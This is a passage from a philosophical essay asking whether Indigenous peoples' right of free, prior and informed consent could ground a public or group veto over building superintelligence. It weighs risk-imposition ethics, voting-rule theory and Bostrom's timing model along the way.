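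Philosophers disagree about similar cases in medicine. Fyfe and Lanphier (2025), in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, discuss Daniel Villiger's argument that patients can validly consent to a treatment that may transform them, even though they can't fully anticipate the result. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, holds that ignorance can undermine a person's consent without reducing her autonomy. On Taylor's view, a public could freely vote for superintelligence without having consented to it.

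Surgery shows how institutions might help. A patient can't know how a new operation will leave her feeling. But an ethics board has reviewed it, she can refuse further treatment, and she can sue if the surgeon is careless. These protections can work without her knowing the outcome, but only if the hospital and the courts still exist afterwards.

If superintelligence went as badly as many signatories fear, it would destroy the institutions that were supposed to make the consent valid. The institutional approach is therefore much more convincing for AI that people can still correct or switch off. This gives the Statement's demand for scientific consensus on control a second purpose, because control would let the public change its mind as well as keep people safe.

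Under FPIC, a people's consent has to cover each phase of a project, so a single referendum on superintelligence would probably not be enough. The public could instead approve training a system within set limits, look at the results, and vote again before anyone released it.

Voters might quickly tire of voting at each stage. *From Clicks to Consensus* makes the same point about data, arguing that it is unreasonable to expect people to be fully informed and to keep making decisions. An assembly could review each stage for them. But approval in stages helps only while people can still stop the project, and the public might not know which vote is its last chance to do so.

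Ignorance is also a better reason to refuse than to accept. Like an Indigenous people, a public that can't find out what superintelligence would do could refuse because the process was poor or because it distrusts the people running it. Refusing might also do harm by delaying cures that nobody can foresee either. But the public can be asked again after it refuses, while accepting may be irreversible.

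### The objection that wider use dilutes the right

If campaigners ignored these difficulties and called a yes vote on superintelligence the public's "free, prior and informed consent", they might harm Indigenous peoples, even if it helped their own cause.

The UN's Indigenous bodies have objected to a similar problem for years. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity refers to "indigenous and local communities" together, and people working on conservation and climate change often shorten this to "IPLC". In July 2023, the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, the Expert Mechanism and the Special Rapporteur issued the *Joint Statement by the UN Mechanisms of Indigenous Peoples*, which urged UN agencies to stop equating Indigenous peoples with minorities, vulnerable groups or local communities, and asked states to stop using the combined term in environmental treaties.

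The three bodies met in Rome the following February to follow this up. In the United Nations' *Outcome Document* (2024), they insist that Indigenous peoples are "collective rights-holders rather than stakeholders, minorities, or local communities". They complain that combined statistics and budgets spread misinformation and encourage assimilation. They also object to rules that let Indigenous representatives take part only alongside other groups.

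Barume warns that if local communities receive Indigenous rights, they may use them against their Indigenous neighbours. In several cases in Africa and Asia, these neighbours had already lost ancestral land to those communities. Barume also describes a community forest scheme, reported by Cameroon's national human rights institution, that put both groups under the same rules. Indigenous peoples did not benefit because local communities dominated the management.

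Indigenous peoples lose protection if they are given the rights of local communities instead of their own. The Convention on Biological Diversity requires states to respect traditional knowledge only "as far as possible and as appropriate", and subject to national law. Barume thinks some states support merging the two groups as a "back-door way" of weakening Indigenous rights.

Barume also argues that a remedy makes no sense for people who never suffered the injury. A voter in Ohio may have excellent reasons to fear superintelligence, but they differ from a dispossessed people's reasons for demanding control of its land. Yet Barume says that the Declaration creates no special rights and only applies universal ones to Indigenous peoples' circumstances. The two claims are compatible because other people can appeal to the universal rights without being able to claim the remedy.

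Other UN participants share the concern. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) welcomed the work on distinguishing Indigenous peoples from local communities. According to a United Nations transcript, the Nordic countries and Greenland jointly welcomed the reports on the harm done by merging the two groups.

This evidence applies only partly to superintelligence. The harm in Cameroon arose because two groups wanted the same forest and one of them ran the scheme. People voting on superintelligence wouldn't be competing with the Sami for grazing land or seats in the Sami Parliament.

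The harm is more likely to come from a government that wins a national referendum, announces that the nation has given its FPIC, and treats the matter as closed when an Indigenous people objects to a data centre on its land. Officials already use the term loosely, as Atomic Energy of Canada did at Chalk River.

### Whether borrowing could strengthen the norm

Extending FPIC to more groups might also help protect Indigenous consent. Amnesty International says that international human rights bodies have applied FPIC only to Indigenous peoples so far, but that other groups have recently gained recognition under it in specific circumstances. A right that more people rely on has more defenders, and a legislature takes less political risk in weakening a consent right that most voters don't have. If those voters had fought for the power to refuse an AI company, they might find it harder to tell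 an Indigenous people that consultation was enough. This is only a guess, and in Cameroon the larger group kept the benefits for itself.

The Expert Mechanism mentions a more encouraging precedent. A UN expert on hazardous substances used article 29 of the Declaration, on hazardous waste, as a basis for reviewing the Rotterdam Convention, which has its own prior informed consent procedure for international trade in dangerous chemicals and pesticides. The expert could draw on an Indigenous standard without treating everyone the treaty protects as an Indigenous people.

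Barume, too, accepts alliances between Indigenous peoples and local communities, including joint campaigns for their respective land rights, as long as the partners recognise that different law applies to each and are open about which has more power.

A campaign about superintelligence could meet this condition fairly easily. It could credit FPIC for its rules on timing and information, and call its own demand "public consent". It would also have to accept that national approval would not count as the Sami's consent to a data centre on their land.

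## Which dissenters could claim a consent right of their own

A Sami reindeer herder who objects to a data centre on her people's land can ask the Sami Parliament to refuse it. She might also object to anyone building superintelligence anywhere, and a schoolteacher in Oslo might object for the same reasons. If the herder has a claim to a separate say and the teacher doesn't, the reason must be something other than the strength of their views.

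Suppose the country with the dam holds a vote on superintelligence, and it passes by six million votes to four million. The losers could claim a consent right in four capacities:

- **As a people.** The valley's 5,000 voters have their own assembly, and it has refused.
- **As a persistent minority**, meaning a group that loses again and again on the matters it cares about most. Imagine a religious community of 40,000 that has lost every national vote on schooling, military service and land use for fifty years.
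- **As people who lost this one vote.** Most of the four million win about as often as they lose.
- **As individuals.** Any of the four million could say that nobody may put her life at risk without her permission.

International law has a developed standard of consent only for peoples. The standard applies when a decision affects an Indigenous people differently from everyone else, and it requires that people to give or refuse consent collectively.

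### Effects that other people do not feel

Almost every law affects Indigenous people along with everyone else, so Anaya thought it unrealistic to require a special consultation each time. Under his test, the state must consult Indigenous peoples when a decision may affect them "in ways not felt by others in society", which he calls a differentiated effect, even if the decision also affects other people. For example, a national land law applies to every farmer, but the state must consult a people that holds its land by custom if the law may have particular consequences for them.

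Human extinction seems to fail this test completely, because the herder and the teacher would both die if superintelligence killed everyone. A Sami lawyer could reply that extinction would also end the Sami languages and Sami reindeer herding, which belong only to the Sami. But Norwegians and every other people would lose their languages and cultures too, so everyone would share that loss, just as they would share the deaths.

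Under Anaya's test, a state would have to consult a people about the water that a data centre takes from its river, but not about a machine that might kill all its members. The test applies to harms that ordinary politics is likely to miss, whatever their size. A voter in the capital who tries to protect his own life also protects a herder's, but he has no similar reason to notice her people's river.

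Ordinary politics may not protect the herder if the decision is made in California, where she has no vote. But the teacher has no vote there either, so Norwegians in general could make the same complaint.

Only some effects of a licence to build superintelligence would fall on everyone alike. The data centres would need land, power and water, and the training data might include a people's stories and songs. If any of this affected a people's particular interests, Anaya's test would require the state to consult them, even though the risk of extinction alone would not.

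It is less clear what the people could then bargain over. Anaya says the procedure should depend on the proposal and the scope of its impact on Indigenous peoples. A consultation that began because of a river would naturally be about the river, and the state might settle it by moving the data centre, which would protect the people's water but give them no say over superintelligence.

### What Indigenous representatives ask of AI

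The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives several examples of data systems affecting Indigenous peoples differently from others in its 2025 study on data. Facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets has misidentified Māori customers. In India, a programme to digitise land records dispossessed Indigenous Adivasi communities because it failed to account for traditional collective ownership, a problem that a city landlord with an individual title would not have had.

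The Expert Mechanism's remedy is Indigenous control. It defines Indigenous data as information that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or may affect them, and it wants their sovereignty to extend to algorithmic models and AI systems. Taken literally, "may affect" could cover much of what a superintelligence would learn from. In the narrower advice attached to the study, the Expert Mechanism asks states and companies to respect FPIC in their work with Indigenous peoples on AI, recognise Indigenous governance of Indigenous data, and invest in Indigenous-led AI projects. None of the advice's 23 paragraphs addresses whether anyone should build superintelligence.

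Speakers at the Expert Mechanism's panel in July 2026 wanted different things, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. The International Indian Treaty Council objected to a planned AI centre near Edmonton, Canada, saying it would use more than seven billion litres of water a year and lacked the consent of the affected treaty nations. The council backed Indigenous calls for a moratorium on new data centres until the dangers to health and land are addressed. Jamie Williams of the Miami Nation of Indiana had once believed that AI could help the tribe rebuild its language, but now thought that no available technology could power it without poisoning the water.

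Others wanted more AI, but on their own terms. The World Amazigh Congress announced an AI platform to help Indigenous institutions protect land and do legal work. A speaker for the Batwa of Burundi hoped AI could improve schooling in remote areas.

The group Action for Human Rights came closest to asking for a veto. It proposed an Indigenous council, set up by law, that could block contracts for public-sector AI projects. The council would have power over governments, but not over a private laboratory training a general model.

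Superintelligence came up only in passing, when a South African speaker listed it with surveillance and digital infrastructure as part of a new wave of extraction. Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaii at McGill University, did not name superintelligence but asked a broader question, "Do we or anyone else on the planet have a right to refusal?" She was discussing how to use AI without damaging communities' lands and waters or the relationships through which they pass on knowledge. Her question applies to the teacher in Oslo as well as the herder, and she did not answer it.

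Nearly all these requests concern effects that would pass Anaya's test, which suggests that the test fits what Indigenous representatives want from AI. But the requests were made at a panel on Indigenous rights, where speakers were likely to raise such effects, and the chair cut several of them off for time, so their silence about superintelligence doesn't show that they accept it.

### Why the right stays with the people

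The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus told the same panel that FPIC cannot be reduced to clicking a box, because "our knowledge is collective". Someone who can give away her own photographs by accepting an app's terms of service has no authority to give away her people's songs.

In its 2018 study, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples treats free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) as a collective right. It points out that six articles of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples deal with FPIC and none of them mentions individuals, although the Declaration gives individuals rights elsewhere. The Expert Mechanism thinks that making FPIC an individual right would defeat its purpose, and it describes the collective character of Indigenous rights as a defence against forced assimilation.

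Individual consent could weaken a community's position. A mining company that has to deal with the valley's assembly needs one agreement, on terms the whole community has discussed. If it needed 5,000 separate signatures instead, it could buy out the poorest households first and wait for the others to give up. An AI company might need even fewer people to agree, since a handful of paid speakers could supply enough recordings to put a language into a model. The rest of the community would have no way to take it out.

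So neither the herder on her own nor a society of AI objectors can use FPIC against superintelligence, even if the society has elected officers and a million members. The society exists because its members agree about AI, and anyone who changes her mind can leave. The Sami, by contrast, remain a people even when they disagree about AI, as they surely do.

### Groups that are not peoples

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka made the best-known liberal case for group rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argued that people choose how to live from the options their culture gives them, so individual freedom depends partly on having a secure culture. A majority already has that security because the state works in its language and keeps its holidays. Special rights can bring a minority closer to the same security.

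Kymlicka assigns different rights to different minority groups. National minorities, such as Indigenous peoples and the Québécois, had their own societies before a larger state absorbed them, and they can claim self-government. Immigrant groups can claim only support and exemptions that let them join the wider society without giving up their customs. For example, a Sikh motorcyclist may be allowed to wear a turban instead of a helmet.

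People who reject superintelligence share a conviction, but they have no language or homeland of their own, and most share their neighbours' culture. Kymlicka's argument gives them no claim to self-government, because it concerns disadvantages that come from the culture a person is born into rather than those that come from holding an unpopular opinion. An exemption is more promising. The teacher might win the right to keep her job without using AI in class, but she would still live in a world with superintelligence.

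The American philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from voting instead of culture. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he defends democracy as a way of publicly treating people as equals when they disagree. On his view, someone who defies a fair vote puts her own judgement above everyone else's. But he thinks a democracy has less authority over a persistent minority. Its members have the same votes as other citizens, yet the society around them reflects other people's choices on nearly everything. This can happen even when the majority sincerely tries to treat the minority well, because it may still go by its own idea of good treatment.

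The religious community of 40,000 fits this description, but most of the four million no-voters don't. The AP-NORC poll suggests that they would be spread across both parties, so they would lose some votes and win others, perhaps one on taxes next year. If losing one vote gave people a right of consent, every vote would have to be unanimous.

The no-voters could answer that this vote is unlike the others. If superintelligence came to run the economy and most of public life, people who lost the vote might have no real say in anything afterwards, so a single defeat would put them in the position of a persistent minority. This goes further than Christiano does, but it is a reasonable use of his argument.

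The argument from irreversibility would apply to war too. Going to war can be just as irreversible, but few people think that everyone who opposed a war had a right to stop it. The argument also depends on the prediction that people could not switch superintelligence off. If they still could, the losers could campaign to do that at the next election, like the losers of any other vote.

Christiano's argument does not give even a true persistent minority a veto. If a democracy has little authority over a group, the group has less reason to obey, but it does not gain authority over the majority.

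### Whether imposing a risk requires consent

Individuals have a more direct argument. Nobody may play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, even if the chamber turns out to be empty and the stranger never finds out. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be shot. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. If the person holding the revolver needs the stranger's permission, a company building superintelligence would seem to need everyone's permission.

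The difficulty, which Steel also raised about medical trials, is that ordinary life is full of small risks to other people. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man making toast, who runs a risk of perhaps one in billions that his toaster will start a fire that kills his neighbour. If every risk required consent, the neighbour could forbid him to make toast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk calls the result "a society of stalemates". Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how slight a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights.

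Smith describes two problems with the obvious fix of requiring consent only above some threshold of risk. Suppose the threshold is a one in 500,000 chance of death, and a man picks at random from 100,000 six-shot revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. He spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger and fires. The chance of killing her is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but he has obviously wronged her.

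Smith takes the other problem from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a one in a thousand chance of harmful exposure. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each have a one in a million chance. Nobody on the river faces a risk above a threshold of one in 500,000, so under a threshold rule he would do better to use the river, even though the chance that at least one person there will be harmfully exposed is nearly two-thirds.

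Neither problem helps the companies building superintelligence. A 10 per cent risk is 50,000 times the threshold in the example, and the companies can't reduce each person's risk by spreading it over more people, because extinction would kill everyone. The objection about toast is also weak here, because ordinary life doesn't require building a superintelligence.

The individual's argument is much weaker if the Statement's safety condition has been met. If scientists agree that the risk has fallen to one in a billion, an objector is in roughly the same position as someone who objects to a neighbour's toaster. She may not believe the scientists. But if people could veto a risk based on their own estimate of it, anyone frightened enough of toasters could stop the neighbours from using them.

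McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbour's right but denies that this makes it wrong, because people may infringe a right when they have a good enough reason. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill and will die without a drug may take it from another person's stockpile when there is no time to ask. Smith replies that rights mean very little if a wish for toast can outweigh them. That is a good objection to McCarthy's treatment of toast, but superintelligence is different, because curing disease is a serious reason to build it. The question would then be whether that reason is serious enough to justify infringing dissenters' rights.

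Smith's own solution is to distinguish two ideas of risk, one based on probability and the other on what normally happens. A toaster that kills someone has malfunctioned, while a loaded revolver that kills someone has worked as designed. People disagree about whether superintelligence is more like the toaster or the revolver. Scher and colleagues cite the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would cause extinction. On that view, extinction is what would normally happen, so superintelligence resembles the revolver. Someone who expects superintelligence to work, with a small chance of disaster, will think it is more like the toaster.

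The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right against risk that others may sometimes override, but he uses fair exchange to decide when they may. One neighbour may make toast because the other may too. More generally, he holds that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Superintelligence fits this badly because a few companies would impose the risk, and a farmer in Kenya has nothing comparable to impose on them. The exchange could still be fair if the medicine and the money reached her. So on Hansson's view it matters who would benefit from superintelligence, and neither of the Statement's conditions covers that.

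Some followers of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, including Johann Frick, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. These followers apply this to risk by comparing each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. The neighbour has almost no complaint about toast, and she gains from a rule that lets her make it too. A 10 per cent chance of death gives a person a strong complaint, so a rule allowing it would be acceptable only if somebody had an even stronger complaint against forbidding it.

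Hansson and Scanlon's followers allow everyday risks such as making toast by dropping the requirement of actual consent. They require instead that the people who create a risk be able to justify it to each person exposed, so a justifiable risk can be imposed even on someone who refuses it. An individual therefore has less power to refuse than FPIC gives the valley's assembly, which may reject a plan simply because it dislikes it.

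Individuals may have something similar in law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers AI's threat to human existence under the right to life and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. The teacher in Oslo has that right without belonging to any particular group or winning any vote. The right could oblige her government to protect her from superintelligence, but her government would still decide how.

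### A people in voluntary isolation

If an isolated people's avoidance of outsiders counted as refusing superintelligence, one people in the Amazon would have refused it for everyone. The refusal would be permanent, because no one is allowed to contact them to ask them to reconsider.

A more plausible reading is that such a people has refused contact and intrusion. It has never heard of superintelligence, so it has no opinion about it. A state can respect the refusal of contact by keeping mines, roads and survey drones out of the territory, whatever it decides about AI elsewhere. These intrusions would also easily meet Anaya's test, because few other people live in a way that a single visit could destroy.

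The risk of extinction is harder to deal with. Anaya's test gives an isolated people no special claim, because everyone shares the risk. Hansson's idea of fair exchange gives them one of the strongest claims, because they would face the same chance of death as everyone else but get none of the medicine, which no doctor could bring without breaking their isolation. They also have no representative who could bargain for something in return. Hansson's philosophical approach therefore protects them better than Anaya's legal test does, but it still doesn't give outsiders a way to obtain their consent.

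### A religious community that refuses AI

The religious community of 40,000 is in almost the opposite position. Suppose its members believe that only humans should teach children, judge disputes or comfort the dying. A law that put AI into every school and court would affect them in a way it would not affect most citizens. They would meet the differentiated-effect condition if it applied to them, but FPIC does not cover them because they are not a people.

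Religious minorities have other protections. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects them, and Kymlicka's exemptions suit them well. They could ask for schools without AI and for a human judge. Agreeing would cost the majority some money but little else.

Kymlicka supports rights that protect a minority from outsiders' decisions, but he is suspicious of rights that let a group restrict its own members. If the elders forbade a sick woman to see a doctor who used AI, they would be using the community's freedom to restrict hers. An Indigenous people can face the same conflict, and the Declaration requires Indigenous institutions to respect international human rights standards.

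If the community also believes that creating a mind greater than a human one is a sin, whoever does it, an exemption can't satisfy it. Like the Catholics in Masley's town who would vote against the mosque, the community wants to control what other people build, and pluralism doesn't support that. It would have a stronger case if it argued that its own way of life could not survive in a world with superintelligence. Its refusal would then be much harder to honour, because protecting the community might mean stopping everyone else.

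### A dying patient who wants superintelligence soon

The dissenters discussed so far have all wanted to stop superintelligence. Suppose instead that the country votes to keep the ban, and that one of the outvoted is a woman with a fatal disease and about a year to live. She thinks superintelligence might cure her.

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, takes her side of the argument seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper considers only the interests of people who are alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have an operation that may kill him, when the disease will kill him without it.

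His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everybody immediately. Building it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The long lifespan does most of the work. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the same calculation would allow a risk of only 33 per cent.

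The 97 per cent is a break-even point, and Bostrom doesn't recommend running such a risk. His later models include the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer, and in many of these models the best choice is a delay of months or a few years. He also finds that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence earlier than people who are healthy and comfortable.

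Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent today and would fall to 5 per cent after ten years of safety research. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 99 per cent chance of surviving those ten years. If she waits, her chance of reaching a long life is 99 per cent of 95 per cent, or about 94 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the launch is now, so waiting is better for her. The dying woman's chance is 90 per cent if the launch is now and practically nothing if it is in ten years. Anyone with more than about a 5 per cent chance of dying during the wait would also do better with a launch now.

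If Frick's method compares only these two people, it seems to favour the patient. She loses nearly everything if the launch is delayed, while the 20-year-old loses four percentage points if it happens early. Scanlon's followers compare complaints one at a time and don't add them up, so for them it doesn't matter that there are many more healthy people than dying ones.

A better objection is that the 90 per cent figure assumes a cure would arrive within a year. Bostrom warns that drugs discovered with AI systems just short of human level would still have to go through long clinical trials, and a superintelligence might face some of the same delay. Much less capable and much less dangerous AI might also find the cure. Another objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, who would never live if humanity went extinct. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal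 Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that the best date overall would depend on important factors he hasn't covered.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding AI up, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has more to gain from an early cure than a 20-year-old, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. People don't always want what would maximize their life expectancy. Bostrom accepts this, and mentions grandparents who might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake.

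The comparison with surgery also fails on consent. A heart patient can accept a high risk because only he bears it, but the dying woman would be accepting the risk for her nurses, her children and several billion strangers. McCarthy would let her take a drug from someone else's stockpile to save her life, but the drug's owner would lose only some medicine, whereas the people she puts at risk would each lose a tenth of their chance of staying alive.

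Still, her case shows that refusing superintelligence can harm people. If a group of dissenters blocked it, she might die of something it would have cured. She too can appeal to the right to life, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to protect that right by improving health. But a consent right like FPIC wouldn't help her, because it would let her refuse superintelligence when she wants it built.

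## When one group's refusal would bind everyone

If the valley's assembly refuses the dam, the country can dam another river. The valley isn't flooded, and everyone else still gets the electricity. A refusal like this is confinable, meaning that others can honour it for the people who refuse and go ahead without them. Many refusals under FPIC are confinable, which makes the standard much easier to accept. For example, a mining company that one people turns away can mine copper somewhere else.

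People who refuse superintelligence because it might kill them cannot limit their refusal to themselves in this way, because a system built abroad could destroy a country that had banned it. Honouring their refusal would therefore mean stopping everyone else, including people who badly want superintelligence, such as the dying patient.

Whether a group's refusal would bind everyone depends largely on what it is refusing. A state can keep a data centre off Sami land and give a religious community schools without AI. Some refusals can be honoured only in part. A village might keep chatbots out of its classrooms, but its children would still have to look for work in an economy that AI had changed.

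When a group can't refuse advanced AI only for itself, others can't permit it only for themselves either. If every group has a veto, any one of them can decide for the whole world by refusing, but without vetoes a single developer can do the same by going ahead.

### The arithmetic of a universal veto

Suppose n groups each have a veto over superintelligence, and each refuses with probability p, independently of the others. Each group consents with probability 1 − p, so the chance that they all consent is (1 − p)^n.

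| Number of groups | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 573 | 0.3% | 56% | 94% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.7% | 61% |

The United States recognised 573 tribes when the philosopher Kyle Whyte, a member of one of them, wrote *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses* (2018). The UN usually estimates that there are about 5,000 Indigenous peoples in the world.

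Even a 1 per cent chance that each group would refuse superintelligence is an optimistic assumption, given that 30 per cent of American adults in a Future of Life Institute survey said nobody should ever build it. For an even chance that all 5,000 groups would consent, each group's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 7,200.

The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, which they wouldn't. They would read the same scientific reports, hear about the same accidents and talk to one another. If they all gave the same answer, the chance of universal consent at p = 1% would be 99%, however many groups there were.

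A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose there is an even chance that the evidence for safety is convincing. Each group has a 0.01 per cent chance of refusing if the evidence is convincing and a 1.99 per cent chance if it isn't. Each group's average chance of refusing is still 1 per cent, but the chance that all 5,000 groups consent rises from practically zero to about 30 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the case where the evidence is convincing.

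For a given average chance of refusal, shared evidence makes approval under a universal veto more likely than the simple formula suggests. But a single group that would refuse whatever the evidence can still block everyone.

The same arithmetic applies to developers. If 50 companies and governments could build superintelligence, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of going ahead regardless of what anyone else wanted, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 39 per cent.

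### Buchanan and Tullock on the price of agreement

The chance of refusal also depends on the voting rule, because a group that can block everyone can demand something valuable in return for its consent. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this problem in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing which later votes he would win.

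A person choosing a rule for group decisions would want to avoid the harm that other people's decisions might do him, which is called an external cost. This cost falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity, because he can then block anything that hurts him. But reaching agreement would also take him time and effort, and this decision-making cost rises as more people have to agree. He should choose the rule that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

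If a rule requires less than unanimous approval and one person demands too much, the others can usually seek someone else's vote. Under unanimity they can't, because they need everyone's consent. Buchanan and Tullock expected the rewards to go to the most stubborn voters, and thought that in a large group the time and effort spent bargaining might approach infinity.

The table below uses invented numbers to compare an ordinary decision with a grave one, in which being overruled costs 100 times as much.

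| Share that must agree | Cost of reaching agreement | Expected cost of being overruled, ordinary decision | Total | Expected cost of being overruled, grave decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 20 | 25 | 2,000 | 2,005 |
| Two-thirds | 8 | 10 | 18 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| 90 per cent | 25 | 2 | 27 | 200 | 225 |
| Everyone | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The two-thirds rule works best for the ordinary decision and unanimity for the grave one. Buchanan and Tullock similarly concluded that a person would accept only a rule that worked almost like unanimity for decisions that could do him severe damage, such as confiscating his property. Their everyday example is zoning, where an owner who wants to change the permitted use of his land may need nearly all his neighbours to agree.

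The result for the grave decision is sensitive to the cost of unanimous agreement, though. If that cost were 300 instead of 200, the 90 per cent rule would be better. With 5,000 groups, or eight billion people, the cost could be far higher than 300.

They saw nothing special about a simple majority and thought 51 per cent was not much better than 49. They also considered a rule under which any one member can act for the whole group. In their example, any resident of a town can order repairs to his own street and bill all the taxpayers, so the town repairs far too many streets. A company that builds superintelligence without asking anyone is in a similar position, because it keeps much of the profit while everyone shares the danger.

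Buchanan and Tullock's theory therefore supports a high threshold for superintelligence, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the valley's people should have their own veto. It assumes that nobody knows which side of future votes they will be on, and the valley's people do know. Buchanan and Tullock admitted that the theory has little relevance where racial, religious or ethnic divisions produce predictable coalitions and one of them starts with a clear advantage.

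### McGann on whom a supermajority protects

The political scientist Anthony McGann argued in *The tyranny of the super majority* (2002) that higher thresholds protect the status quo, and so protect only the minorities that are happy with it.

One of his examples has eight voters in three camps, of three, three and two. Under majority rule, a proposal needs five votes, which any two camps can supply, so the camp of two has as much bargaining power as the others. If the rule requires six votes, the two larger camps can pass a proposal together, but neither can pass one with the small camp, which loses all its influence. If the rule requires seven, nothing passes without votes from all three camps, so whoever benefits from the existing arrangements keeps what they have.

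McGann also asked which rule a person should choose if he knew nothing about his future position and wanted to limit the worst that could happen to him. The worst outcome is a bad law that he can't find enough allies to overturn. Raising the threshold makes it harder to overturn any law, so majority rule gives him the most protection. Coalitions under majority rule are unstable, which McGann considered an advantage because the losers can later break up the winning coalition by offering some of its members a better deal.

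American history gives him some support. For decades, southern senators blocked civil rights laws with the filibuster, which lets a minority of the Senate hold up a bill. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, says that supermajority rules for legislation protect the interests of legislative minorities, but arguably not their rights.

McGann's argument is harder to apply to superintelligence. Majority rule protects losers because they can win a later vote, but people who lost a vote on superintelligence might never get that chance. McGann said that anyone who favours a supermajority rule must believe that change threatens minorities more than a failure to change does. That belief is reasonable when the change is a machine that might cause human extinction, though it would be strange to hold it about laws in general.

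His other condition is that people must know what the status quo will be. A law can stay the same while technology changes its effect. A ban on training runs above a fixed size might prevent superintelligence today but might no longer do so in ten years, when developers might need much less computing power. If changing the ban required a supermajority, the rule its supporters had relied on to protect it would then make it harder for them to tighten it.

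### The people who lose by waiting

A group that vetoes superintelligence leaves the world as it is, which suits some people much better than others. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock treated a missed chance at worthwhile joint action the same way as harm that one person does to another. The political scientist Douglas Rae, one of the critics McGann drew on, pointed out that when a group disagrees, any decision goes against somebody's will, including a decision to do nothing.

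So the dissenters can't claim to impose nothing on the dying patient. Their best answer is still that the public can reverse a refusal but perhaps not an acceptance. But a reversal would come too late for people who die in the meantime, so the dissenters also have to compare the many deaths a wrong refusal would cause with the human extinction a wrong acceptance could cause.

This answer also assumes that the groups might say yes when asked again. If 5,000 groups each hold a veto and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them consent is 0.7 per cent. If they were asked every year, and each year's answers were independent, the average wait for universal consent would be about 150 years. A universal veto would therefore come close to a permanent ban, even if every group meant its refusal to be temporary.

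That is acceptable to someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, however long people prepared. But someone who thinks scientists might make it safe within twenty years should want a rule that lets people change their minds.

### Drexler's plan to leave almost everyone better off

Buchanan and Tullock proposed getting unanimous agreement by compensating the people who would otherwise lose. For example, if a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' houses, the town could tax the neighbours, who would gain from cleaner air, and give the money to the factory's owners to pay for a filter. If cleaner air is worth more to the neighbours than the filter costs, some payment would leave everyone better off.

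K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks advanced AI could make payments of this kind easy to afford. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Drexler (2018) proposed aiming for futures that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer to the present. The word "Paretotopian" refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

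Suppose two countries each own half of the world's resources, or 0.5 units. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one country takes 90 per cent of it, the other is left with 0.15 units and is much worse off, so the two have good reason to fight. If the total grows a thousandfold with the same split, the country with the smaller share still gets 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

Drexler adds that taking the larger share would hardly be worth the risk. He values resources on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase is worth the same. Splitting the thousandfold total equally gives each country three tenfold increases, while taking 90 per cent gives the greedy country about 3.26. That country would do better to share if trying to take more carried more than about an 8 per cent chance of a conflict that left it back where it started.

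The proposal could make unanimous consent much more likely. If a believable promise of abundance cut each group's chance of refusing from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the chance that all 5,000 groups would consent would rise from 0.7 per cent to 61 per cent.

In a later essay of the same title in his newsletter, AI Prospects, Drexler describes the goal as a future in which "(almost) everyone is better off". If everyone had a veto, the people who would not be better off could block that future. Drexler acknowledges that greater wealth does not satisfy people who want power over others, and only partly helps people who care about their relative status. The essay also leaves aside the deep disruption that he thinks very advanced technology will bring in any case.

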